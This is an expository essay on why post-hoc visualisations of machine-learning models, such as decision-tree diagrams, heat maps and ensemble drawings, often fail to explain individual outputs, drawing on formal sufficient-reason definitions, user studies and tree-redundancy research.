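# The limits of post-hoc visualisation as an explanation of how complex models compute their outputs

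## What is drawn after training, and what an explanation must do

Post-hoc visualisation means making pictures of a machine-learning model after training. The pictures show the model's parts, activity or behaviour, and range from decision-tree diagrams to coloured overlays on photographs and wiring diagrams of language models. People often use them to find out why a model produced a particular output. The computer that runs a model stores all of it, so a complete display is always possible in principle. Would displaying every part of a model explain its output?

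Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the networks of their day worked. Yet a researcher can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under a hundred lines of code, and after training has every weight and every elementary operation. An experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be missed even with every weight available. The researchers trained small networks to play simple games on a ten-by-ten board, then gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, a network's complete list of about seventeen thousand weights, with no tools and no way to run the network. For a whack-a-mole game, Astra located all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs. But it got the mechanics wrong, saying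 that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to hit the mole with a separate action. A coloured grid of the first-layer weights shows a human viewer much the same layout, but it does not show which action hits the mole.

### Models and their parts

A trained model is a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs. Its input variables are the quantities it receives, such as an age or a pixel value, and its parameters are the values that training sets. We specify how models learn, but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). What they learn depends on the data.

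A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests. An input starts at the root, each test sends it down a branch, and the leaf it reaches holds the output. The tests it meets along the way form its path. Suppose a lender's tree first tests whether an applicant has a guarantor and approves anyone who does. Everyone else is tested for a steady income, and those who pass are tested for a clean repayment record. The tree approves those who pass both tests and refuses the rest.

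An ensemble combines the outputs of many smaller models. A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting trains trees one after another, and each new tree is fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier ones got wrong.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

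### Transparency and post-hoc interpretation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Post-hoc interpretation may be useful even when the mechanism stays hidden. Lipton's examples of post-hoc interpretation include captions written by a second model, pictures of what a network has learned, and lists of similar past cases.

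Lipton looks for transparency at three levels:

- **Simulatability** belongs to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.
- **Decomposability** belongs to the parts. Each input variable, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as a test for "diastolic blood pressure over 150" does.
- **Algorithmic transparency** belongs to the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training converges to a unique solution; for deep networks no such guarantee was available.

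A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Training a linear model on thousands of input variables is well understood mathematically, but nobody can hold the resulting model in mind. Decomposability also needs care, because a part that looks meaningful can mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age or weak immunity.

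The terms are still in use, but their meanings have shifted. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort sixteen methods by the same three properties, but they apply "algorithmic transparency" to the route from input to output, so a method that classifies each case by its nearest stored neighbours counts as algorithmically transparent.

Simulatability can mean following a model's computation for one input or grasping the whole model, and decision trees show the difference. Lipton points out that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of one path. If every path contains $d$ yes/no tests, a full tree has $2^d$ leaves. At a depth of 20 that is 1,048,576 leaves, yet any one input goes through only 20 tests. A person could follow one applicant through such a tree in a few minutes but would never take in the whole. For this reason Lipton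 denies that trees are interpretable by nature, since a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Billa and colleagues count ordinary trees as simulatable only under a depth limit, which in their experiments never exceeds six.

The word "post-hoc" can be confusing, because a visualisation made after training can still provide transparency in Lipton's sense. A diagram of a decision tree's tests is one example.

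### Structure, activity and behaviour

Sorting pictures by what they display is more informative. Some show **structure**, meaning the parts of the model and how they connect, without reference to any particular input. Examples are the full diagram of the lender's tree, with its three tests and four leaves, and the coloured grid of weights from the game networks.

Others show **activity on one input**, as the tree diagram does when one applicant's path is drawn in bold. For a network, the equivalent might be the activations that one photograph produces, or a heat map that colours parts of the photograph by their estimated influence on the output. Such pictures are local, and Lipton warned that an input one pixel away can give a very different heat map.

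A picture of **behaviour over many inputs** could be a chart comparing the lender's approval rates for applicants with and without a steady income. Feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, also fits here because it summarises a search across possible inputs.

What a picture shows limits what a viewer can conclude from it. The bold path does not show how the tree would treat anyone else. The chart of approvals would show that income matters on average, but not that it makes no difference for an applicant with a guarantor.

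### Reasons for a single output

Asking for the reasons behind one output is a narrower request than asking to see the model, and it has an exact form. Take a model $f$ with a set $N$ of input variables, and an input $v$ for which $f(v) = c$. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use the term sufficient reason for a minimal set of the input's own values that settles the output whatever the other values are. A set of variables $S \subseteq N$ gives a sufficient reason when

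$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x) = c,$$

and no smaller set inside $S$ does the same. A contrastive explanation is a set $T \subseteq N$ whose change could alter the output while everything else stays as it was:

$$\exists x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin T\big) \text{ and } f(x) \neq c,$$

again with no smaller set inside $T$ that would do. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give both definitions in this form, under the name "abductive explanation" for the sufficient reason. They illustrate them with a function of three yes/no inputs that has the same logic as the lender's rule: approve if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a steady income and a clean record.

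| Steady income | Clean record | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Ana has a steady income, a blemished record and no guarantor, and the lender refuses her. Her record and her lack of a guarantor together form a sufficient reason, because the decision is "refuse" in both rows with those two values. Neither value is enough alone, since the lender approves applicants who have a blemished record and a guarantor, and also those who have no guarantor but a good income and record. Her income is not part of the reason, although it appears on her path through the tree. She has two contrastive explanations, the record and the guarantor, because changing either one could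 have led to approval.

Ben has all three advantages and gets his loan. His guarantor alone is a sufficient reason for the approval, and so are his income and record together. Reversing the approval would require taking away the guarantor and also spoiling either the income or the record, so the contrastive explanations are {income, guarantor} and {record, guarantor}. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason, so it applies to Ana's refusal but not to Ben's approval. With more input variables, a single decision can have very many sufficient reasons, and a picture that shows one of them may leave the viewer unaware of the rest.

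Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that every sufficient reason is a minimal set of variables that shares at least one member with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. In Ana's case, the contrastive explanations are {record} and {guarantor}, so a sufficient reason must include both variables.

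A contrastive explanation identifies a change that can alter the output, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If Ana clears her record but loses her job in the same month, the lender will still refuse her. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add a stronger kind of explanation, which also lists the values that must not change. For Ana, a clean record guarantees approval if she keeps her income, while a guarantor ensures it unconditionally.

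Neither definition refers to the model's internal structure. If the lender replaced the tree with a neural network that reproduces the eight rows, Ana's reason would be the same, but every picture of the model's structure would change.

### The prediction test

Someone who knows Ana's sufficient reason can predict that the lender will refuse anyone else with a blemished record and no guarantor. This suggests testing any picture by whether it helps a viewer predict the model's output on new inputs or after a change to the model's parts.

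Experimenters have run the first half of the test with people. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish forward simulation, in which participants predict the output for a new input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output when the input changes. They measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, and kept the explained examples separate from the forward-test items so that the explanations could not reveal the answers. Of five methods, only two produced a clear gain in any test. One, which fits a small linear model around each input, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tabular data. The other, which compares an input with typical examples, raised it by between 9 and 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict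 how much the explanations helped them, which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by asking viewers whether they feel they understand.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned the comparison into a score. If $\psi^{(K)}$ stands for a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ for one who has studied the same examples without them, then

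$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}.$$

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. In one trial, the model sorted huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. After three training sessions, people who had seen no heat maps predicted its answer 62.9% of the time, and people who had seen one type of heat map did so 84.1% of the time, a ratio of 1.34. Colin and colleagues, who ran the trial, also observe that a list of all a model's parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation but far too complex for anyone to use.

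Many of these papers call what they measure "simulatability", using Lipton's word more loosely than he did. A person who has noticed the snow behind the wolves can predict the model fairly well without being able to carry out any step of its calculation. The reverse also happens. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how the predictions and explanations changed, yet they predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, even when the model was linear. Because human studies are slow and costly, some researchers now use language models in place of human viewers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that these models can predict outputs without using the explanation.

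The second half of the test concerns interventions, meaning changes to the model's internal parts. From the lender's diagram, anyone can predict that Ana would get her loan if a programmer deleted the record test and approved everyone who reached it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both halves in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must be predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. A picture that passes only the first half may show only a correlation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that if a part is a cause of the output, altering it should change the behaviour predictably.

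A complete list of weights can sometimes serve as an explanation. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write the weights of a network for the arcade game Breakout directly, without training, and about 96% of them stayed at zero. Two language models then translated the weights into ordinary program code without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The comparison with the whack-a-mole network is loose, because the language models had software for analysing the weights. But the written network also follows an explicit plan, in which two units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land. How much a full display explains seems to depend on how compactly the model can be described and on who is reading.

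Some authors ask less of an explanation. Philosophers have no agreed general theory of explanation, and Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, require only details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a given audience. Lipton allows that an interpretation can be informative without revealing a model's inner workings, as when a diagnostic model points a doctor to similar past cases. Those cases may help the doctor make a better decision, even if the doctor still can't predict the model's output for the next patient. A picture can be useful in the same way, but Lipton adds that anyone who offers a post-hoc interpretation should set a clear objective for it and produce evidence that it meets that objective.

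## What the diagram of a single decision tree shows

Decision trees have the best reputation for readability of all the models that people draw. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave trees an "A+" for interpretability. That grade is fair for how clearly the diagram shows what a tree computes, but the diagram answers some other questions less clearly, such as why an applicant got a particular answer.

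### From training data to drawing

Most learning algorithms build a tree from the root down. At each node the algorithm tries every available test and keeps the one that best separates the classes. The classic algorithm CART measures this with an index called Gini impurity, as Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) note in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*. For a group of cases in which a share $p_k$ belongs to class $k$, the impurity is

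$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

The Gini impurity of a group is the chance that two cases drawn at random from it, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 when the whole group belongs to one class and 0.5 when two classes are evenly mixed.

Suppose the lender trained its tree on eight past applicants, one for each row of the earlier table of decisions. The lender approved five and refused three, so the impurity at the root is $1 - (5/8)^2 - (3/8)^2 \approx 0.469$. Each candidate test splits the eight applicants into two groups, and the algorithm averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size.

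| Test | Applicants without it | Applicants with it | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 approved, 3 refused (0.375) | 4 approved (0) | 0.188 |
| Steady income | 2 approved, 2 refused (0.5) | 3 approved, 1 refused (0.375) | 0.438 |
| Clean record | 2 approved, 2 refused (0.5) | 3 approved, 1 refused (0.375) | 0.438 |

The guarantor test lowers the average impurity by far the most, so it goes at the root. Everyone with a guarantor gets a loan, so that branch ends in a leaf. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on the four applicants without one. Income and record tie, since either test lowers the average impurity from 0.375 to 0.25. Something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns in the data file, has to break the tie, and in the lender's tree income came first.

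For a numerical variable such as age, the algorithm also searches over thresholds. It stops splitting when a group is pure or the tree reaches a size limit, and many algorithms then prune branches that add little.

The standard plot in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, shows each node as a box containing the test, the impurity, the number of training cases that reached the node and how they divide between the classes. It can also show the majority class. The lender's root box would contain the guarantor test, an impurity of 0.469, a count of eight, the division into five and three, and "approve". A leaf's box has the same entries except the test. To trace Ana's path, a viewer takes the "no" branch at the guarantor test, the "yes" branch at income and the "no" branch at record, and arrives at "refuse".

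A diagram of a single decision tree shows the whole model, including every test, threshold and output, so for a small tree it passes both halves of the prediction test. The impurities and counts describe the training data, and removing them would not change any output.

Those extras matter when someone reads a leaf as a rule about the world. Nemecek and colleagues show a tree trained on COMPAS records of US defendants to predict who will re-offend within two years. One leaf predicts re-offending for defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences. That prediction was right for 66.8% of the training cases in the leaf but only 60% of new ones. A viewer could work out the training accuracy from the class counts, but the plot does not show the accuracy on new cases. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose judging a tree by its least accurate leaf. On another dataset, the worst leaf of a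 CART tree was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the worst leaf of a tree that had similar overall accuracy but was trained to improve its worst leaf.

### Paths and reasons

People usually explain a tree's output by reading out the path. Every path is a sufficient condition for its output, because any input that meets the same tests reaches the same leaf. But a path can include tests that aren't needed to guarantee the output, as the income test on Ana's path showed.

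*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) examines how common this is. One of its examples is a tree for tic-tac-toe that looks at five squares of a finished board and predicts whether x has won. The tree came from OSDT, a program that searches for the best tree with few leaves, so it is small and carefully built. Its eight paths are below, with a dash for each square that a path does not test.

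| Middle | Top left | Bottom right | Bottom left | Top right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | – | – | – | win |
| not x | x | – | x | – | win |
| not x | x | – | not x | x | win |
| not x | x | – | not x | not x | no win |
| not x | not x | not x | – | – | no win |
| not x | not x | x | x | – | win |
| not x | not x | x | not x | x | win |
| not x | not x | x | not x | not x | no win |

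A board with an x in the bottom-right and top-right corners and no x in the other three squares reaches "win" by one of the longest paths, which has five tests. Of the three paths that end in "no win", one requires the bottom-right corner not to be x, and the other two require the top-right corner not to be x. A board with an x in both corners therefore can't follow any of them, whatever is in the other squares. The two corners are a sufficient reason for the "win", and the other three variables on the path are redundant. A viewer who sees the path in bold might well conclude that the empty middle square mattered.

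The path can also miss a reason completely. If x holds all four corners but not the middle, the board reaches "win" after tests of the middle, the top left and the bottom left. The two left-hand corners are a sufficient reason, but so are the two right-hand corners, which the path doesn't test.

Better training cannot always remove the redundancy. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function that outputs 1 if at least one of $m$ yes/no variables is 1:

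$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \dots \lor x_m.$$

Suppose an alarm sounds if any of $m$ sensors detects smoke. A decision tree for this alarm tests the sensors one at a time, in some order. A "yes" settles the output and leads to a leaf, while a "no" leaves the same problem with one sensor fewer. One path therefore contains $m - 1$ "no" answers and a final "yes". That "yes" alone is a sufficient reason for the alarm, yet the path is $m$ tests long, so the ratio of the path's length to the reason's length grows without limit as $m$ grows. This holds for every tree that computes the function exactly without pointless tests, including the smallest.

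Any tree for the lender's rule must also contain redundancy. An applicant with only a guarantor has one sufficient reason for approval, so a tree without redundancy would need a path that tests only for the guarantor. It would also need a path that tests only for a steady income and a clean record, for applicants who have just those two. Ben has all three, so he would fit both paths, but each input to a tree follows exactly one. Izza and colleagues show that, in general, a tree avoids redundancy only when its paths are all minimal reasons that never overlap in this way, and they argue that few functions met in practice allow this.

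Their measurements support that. All 24 example trees they checked from textbooks and surveys had at least one redundant path. In the opening example of the 1984 book that introduced CART, two of the four paths are redundant, the same as in the lender's tree. In trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant, even though both are designed for interpretability. The researchers also trained trees on a large collection of public datasets with two other programs. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant with the first program and 46.9% with the second. With the first program, no paths were redundant on a dataset of handwritten digits, but 73% were redundant on a lending dataset, and these covered 80% of possible inputs.

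Deep trees had the largest gaps. In one tree for thyroid disease, a path of 40 tests reduced to a reason with five or six variables. This is partly because deep trees often test the same variable several times with different thresholds.

The same paper gives a method for removing the redundant variables. It starts with all the variables on the path and drops them one at a time, putting a variable back if dropping it opens a path to a different output. The variables that remain form a minimal sufficient reason. The running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of variables. For trees that took 70 seconds to train on average, removing the redundancy from a whole tree took about 0.06 seconds. No known method finds the shortest possible reason quickly in every case, but a minimal one is enough to get rid of irrelevant variables.

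The definition needs adjusting for trees whose leaves hold numbers, such as interest rates, because a tiny change in the rate hardly counts as a different answer. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) treats two outputs as the same when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The reason then depends on the tolerance as well as the tree.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations, and that their real advantage is that a computer can explain them quickly. The first conclusion is a little too harsh, because a path accurately records what the tree did with an input, which is what a programmer looking for a faulty test needs. The path misleads only when someone presents it as the reason for the output. The remedy also requires more than the path, since each step has to check the branches that the input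 did not take. A person can do this by eye on the lender's tree, but a tree with hundreds of leaves requires software, and the result is a short list of variables that the plot does not display.

### How well people read trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 respondents 98 questions about classification trees. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. All 69 did the classification task, and 52 went on to the rest. The four tasks with right and wrong answers gave these results.

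| Task | What respondents had to do | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a described animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which values must change, must stay or are irrelevant if the animal is to fall in another given class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

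People could follow a path almost without error. They did worse when asked which variables were irrelevant, which is close to the problem of redundant tests, and worse again when asked to learn something new about the animals from the tree. The validation score looks high partly because the question has only two answers, so guessing would get about half right. Experience made little difference to validation but a lot to the harder tasks. Respondents with a doctorate in data mining got 96% of the explanation questions and 89% of the discovery questions right, compared with 83% and 64% for students.

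The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node and the "question depth", which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer a question. Question depth mattered most. In the classification task, greater depth significantly lengthened answer times in 13 of 18 comparisons and raised the rated difficulty in 16. In the other tasks, accuracy also fell with depth, but not significantly. When people rated how comprehensible a whole tree was, however, their ratings correlated with the number of leaves at 0.97. The two results fit Lipton's distinction between following one path and understanding the whole model. Piltaver and colleagues advise putting the most common and most important cases near the root, where people reach them after a few tests.

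Respondents also compared drawing styles. On a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred the coloured diagrams of the data-mining program Orange to indented plain text by an average of 2.31, and meaningful variable names to meaningless ones by 1.54. These are opinions, and the study did not test whether the preferred drawings led to better answers.

The scores may not carry over to other trees and readers. The respondents were computing researchers, staff and students, and most had some training in data mining. They read instructions and had to pass a practice question before each task. The subject was familiar to everyone. The largest tree had 11 leaves, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending the results to large trees. For comparison, one of the deep trees that Izza and colleagues examined had 9,969 nodes.

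*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) later tested 49 people without technical training, recruited online. They read explanations, in words rather than drawings, of trees that predict heart disease. Some explanations described only the patient's path, and others listed every rule in the tree that leads to "high risk". Participants then marked the variables they thought the model had used. With the harder trees, the share of variables they marked wrongly rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for single paths and from 0.19 to 0.30 for lists of rules. Their ratings of how well they understood stayed about the same, between 0.67 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in Hase and Bansal's experiments, people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood the model.

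Some of those answers may have been wrongly marked as errors. The researchers counted every variable on the path as part of the correct answer. They introduced conditions that seemed to point the other way with "even if", as in an example where a patient has high risk because of his weight and drinking, even if he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. In the harder cases, about half or more of the participants left out the "even if" variables. But in the printed example those variables are redundant. The tree also assigns high risk to heavy smokers and to people with high cholesterol, so this patient's weight and drinking are enough to determine his result. A participant who left out smoking and cholesterol would have given the minimal reason and lost marks for it. Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute the omissions to ambiguous wording, which may also be true.

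Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used rules from decision trees to train people to recognise when a patient might have cancer and need further tests. How well people learned depended on characteristics of the tree. The team then built a model to predict which trees people would understand. Using it to choose trees improved both understanding and performance on a second dataset, about Crohn's disease. This suggests that when there is more than one good tree, it is worth choosing one with its readers in mind.

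### Other trees from the same data

There usually is, as the tie in the lender's data shows. Suppose the training data contain one more applicant exactly like Ana, also refused. The guarantor test is still chosen at the root. Among the five applicants without a guarantor, a test of the record now lowers the average impurity to 0.2, while a test of income lowers it only to 0.267. The record test therefore moves above the income test, and Ana's path shrinks to "no guarantor, no clean record, refuse", with no redundant test. One extra case has changed the diagram and the explanation people would read from it, although the new tree makes the same decision as the old one for every possible applicant.

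In larger trees, a change near the root can alter everything below it, because each split determines which cases reach the later splits, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), written for physicists, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree and make its physical meaning harder to interpret. With enough data the different trees perform equally well, but with small samples their performance can also vary a great deal. Medical data often arrive gradually, so a hospital that retrains its tree as new patients come in may find that the diagram its doctors have learned changes noticeably. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* tries to reduce this problem by training for stability.

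Searching for the best whole tree, instead of choosing one split at a time, makes the tree only slightly more stable. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) compares the two approaches on trees that predict the time until an event such as death. The globally optimised trees were more stable because they tended to come closer to the true tree. But they also had more ways to fit chance patterns in a particular dataset, since the search covers many more possible trees.

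Even with the data fixed, many trees may do about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and researchers call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list the complete set for trees with few leaves. They score a tree by its error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, so that lower is better, and keep every tree that satisfies

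$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves} \;\le\; (1 + \varepsilon) \times \text{best score}.$$

For the COMPAS data, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a margin of 15%, the set contains about $10^{12}$ trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports that only ten yes/no variables and a depth of four can be enough for more than $10^{12}$ near-best trees.

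The trillion trees are separate diagrams but not necessarily rival accounts of re-offending, so the two versions of the lender's tree would count separately even though they always agree. The 15% margin is also generous, since a tree scoring 0.40 would still qualify if the best score were 0.35. And the set is a tiny fraction of the more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees of depth four or less on ten yes/no variables. Still, anyone who concludes from one tree in such a set that its variables are the ones that matter is relying on which tree happened to be selected. Xin and colleagues point out that a variable can be important to one model without being important in general. They therefore use the range of a variable's importance across all the near-best trees, which no single diagram can show.

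Arslan and colleagues' program lists the trees in the set from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first few thousand and look among them for one that is smaller or fairer, or that omits an unwanted variable. A hospital could look for a tree that its doctors find easy to follow, and might lose very little accuracy by using it.

### Why this tree, and whether its tests are causes

The finished diagram shows almost nothing about how training produced it. The lender's plot gives the impurities of the tests that were chosen but not of those that were rejected, so a reader cannot tell that income and record had tied. Nor does a plot with thirty leaves show whether six would have been enough. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, so common algorithms choose one good split at a time. The resulting tree can be arbitrarily larger than the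 best one, as Arslan and colleagues note. Checking whether a smaller tree would have been enough requires the training data and the algorithm's settings.

The training data may not show what causes an outcome either. Any test that separates the classes lowers Gini impurity, whatever produced the separation. In the tic-tac-toe tree, an x in both right-hand corners guarantees the output "win", but it is only evidence of an actual win, which takes three in a row. The tree never tests the square between those corners. Its predictions are correct about 83% of the time.

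The difference is easy to spot on a game board, where everyone knows the rules, but harder to spot with loans. Suppose the lender had trained its tree on whether people repaid, and applicants with guarantors repaid more often only because they came from richer families. The guarantor test would still separate people who repaid from those who didn't, and would still be at the root. If Ana persuaded a friend to act as guarantor, the tree's output would change, as the diagram shows, but she would be no more likely to repay. Xin and colleagues suggest that users might choose, from the many near-best trees, one that agrees with their causal hypotheses, but users would already need to have those hypotheses from experiments or knowledge of the subject.

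## Why a large ensemble cannot be read tree by tree

Software can draw every tree in an ensemble as exactly as it draws the lender's single tree, so a set of drawings can contain the whole model. But the model's output depends on how the trees combine, which no single drawing shows. A viewer who studies the trees one at a time can miss what decided a case, or focus on a variable that made no difference to it.

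### Votes and sums

In a random forest, each tree outputs a class, known as its vote, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. For trees $T_1, \dots, T_M$ and an input $x$,

$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{t=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[T_t(x) = c],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[T_t(x) = c]$ is 1 if tree $t$ outputs class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Breiman defined forests this way, but some software departs from his rule. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, had to modify scikit-learn for their experiments because it uses the trees' probability estimates instead of plain votes. The difference can change an output. If three trees put the probability of approval at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, approval wins the vote by two to one, but the average is only 0.43, so the averaging forest refuses.

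Boosting adds numbers together. For a quantity such as income, the prediction is

$$F(x) = F_0 + \nu \sum_{t=1}^{M} h_t(x),$$

where $F_0$ is a starting value, usually the average over the training data, $h_t(x)$ is the number in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$, and $\nu$ is a factor of at most 1 that shrinks each tree's contribution. Training fits each tree to the residuals, which are the errors that remain after all the earlier trees. For a yes/no decision, the program compares the total with a threshold.

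A leaf in a boosted tree holds a correction to the running total, and its value depends on what the earlier trees have accounted for. For example, suppose eight imaginary households have an average income of 54 (in thousands of dollars), and $\nu = 1$. The first tree adds or subtracts 26 depending on whether a household has two earners. The second tests whether it has children.

| Household | Number | Income | After tree 1 | Residual | Tree 2 adds | Prediction |
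|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two earners, children | 3 | 76 | 80 | −4 | −6 | 74 |
| Two earners, no children | 1 | 92 | 80 | +12 | +6 | 86 |
| One earner, children | 1 | 16 | 28 | −12 | −6 | 22 |
| One earner, no children | 3 | 32 | 28 | +4 | +6 | 34 |

Households with children have an average income of 61, against 47 for the others, because most of them have two earners. Anyone who saw only the second tree would conclude that their incomes are lower. If the test for children had come first, its leaves would have held +7 for children and −7 for no children. The −6 makes sense only as a correction to a prediction that already accounts for the number of earners. In a real ensemble, the four-hundredth tree corrects the total of the 399 trees before it, and a drawing of that tree shows none of them.

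### Thirty-two thousand rules

A viewer who keeps the running total in mind still has a great deal to read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) predicts household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, which has about 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. Its first model is a single four-leaf tree that uses the spouse's years of education and the respondent's self-identified class. Four sentences, one for each leaf, describe this tree completely.

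They then trained a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep. A tree of that depth has up to $2^6 = 64$ leaves, so the ensemble has up to $500 \times 64 = 32{,}000$ rules. The gain in accuracy was large. On new households the small tree had an $R^2$ of 0.28 and the ensemble 0.55. This measure compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average income $\bar{y}$ for everyone:

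$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0.

Each household satisfies only 500 of the 32,000 rules, one in each tree. Following it through the ensemble takes up to 3,000 tests and 500 additions. At two seconds a test, a patient person could do this in an hour and forty minutes, plus time for the arithmetic. They would then have the prediction and a list of 500 corrections, most of them probably small. Reading all 32,000 rules at ten seconds each would take about 89 hours. Each rule is also less informative than a rule from the four-leaf tree, because it gives only one of the 500 corrections rather than the predicted income.

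Breiman, who invented random forests, made the classic statement of the problem in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. As Liu and colleagues quote him, he rated forests "A+" as predictors but wrote that "on interpretability, they rate an F". He called working through the "tangled web" behind a vote of 100 trees "a Herculean task". Yet he did not advise going back to single trees. He thought it was a mistake to see the problem as a choice between accuracy and interpretability, since the point of a model is to provide useful information about how the outcome relates to the other variables.

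Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from the income ensemble that kept most of its accuracy, and a viewer could read these instead of the trees. But the rules are a different and simpler model. Understanding the original ensemble involves a further obstacle, which arises even when there is very little to read.

### Reasons that no single tree contains

For example, a forest could have three trees with one test each. The first tree outputs $x_1$, the second $x_2$ and the third $x_3$, each of which is 0 or 1. The input $(1, 1, 0)$ gets two votes for 1 and one for 0, so the forest outputs 1.

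The sufficient reason is $\{x_1, x_2\}$. With both values fixed at 1, two trees vote for 1 whatever $x_3$ is. Neither value is enough alone, because the other two variables could both be 0. No single tree contains this reason, since each tests only one variable. Each drawing is as simple as a decision tree can be, but none shows the voting rule that explains the output.

Real trees share variables, which adds another complication. Izza and Marques-Silva describe a small forest that predicts heart disease:

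- **Tree 1** outputs "yes" if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, and "no" otherwise.
- **Tree 2** first tests for good circulation. If circulation is good it outputs "no". Otherwise it outputs "yes" for a weight above 75 and "no" for any other weight.
- **Tree 3** also starts with circulation. If it is good, the output depends on whether the arteries are blocked, and if it is poor, on whether there is chest pain.

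A patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote "yes" and Tree 2 votes "no", so the forest outputs "yes". Circulation makes no difference to this patient's result, though someone reading the three paths might take it for the most important variable because it is at the root of two trees. If circulation were good, the patient would follow the other branch of Tree 3, where blocked arteries also lead to a "yes" vote. The sufficient reason for the output is blocked arteries and chest pain. The drawing of Tree 2 doesn't help explain the output, because that tree voted "no".

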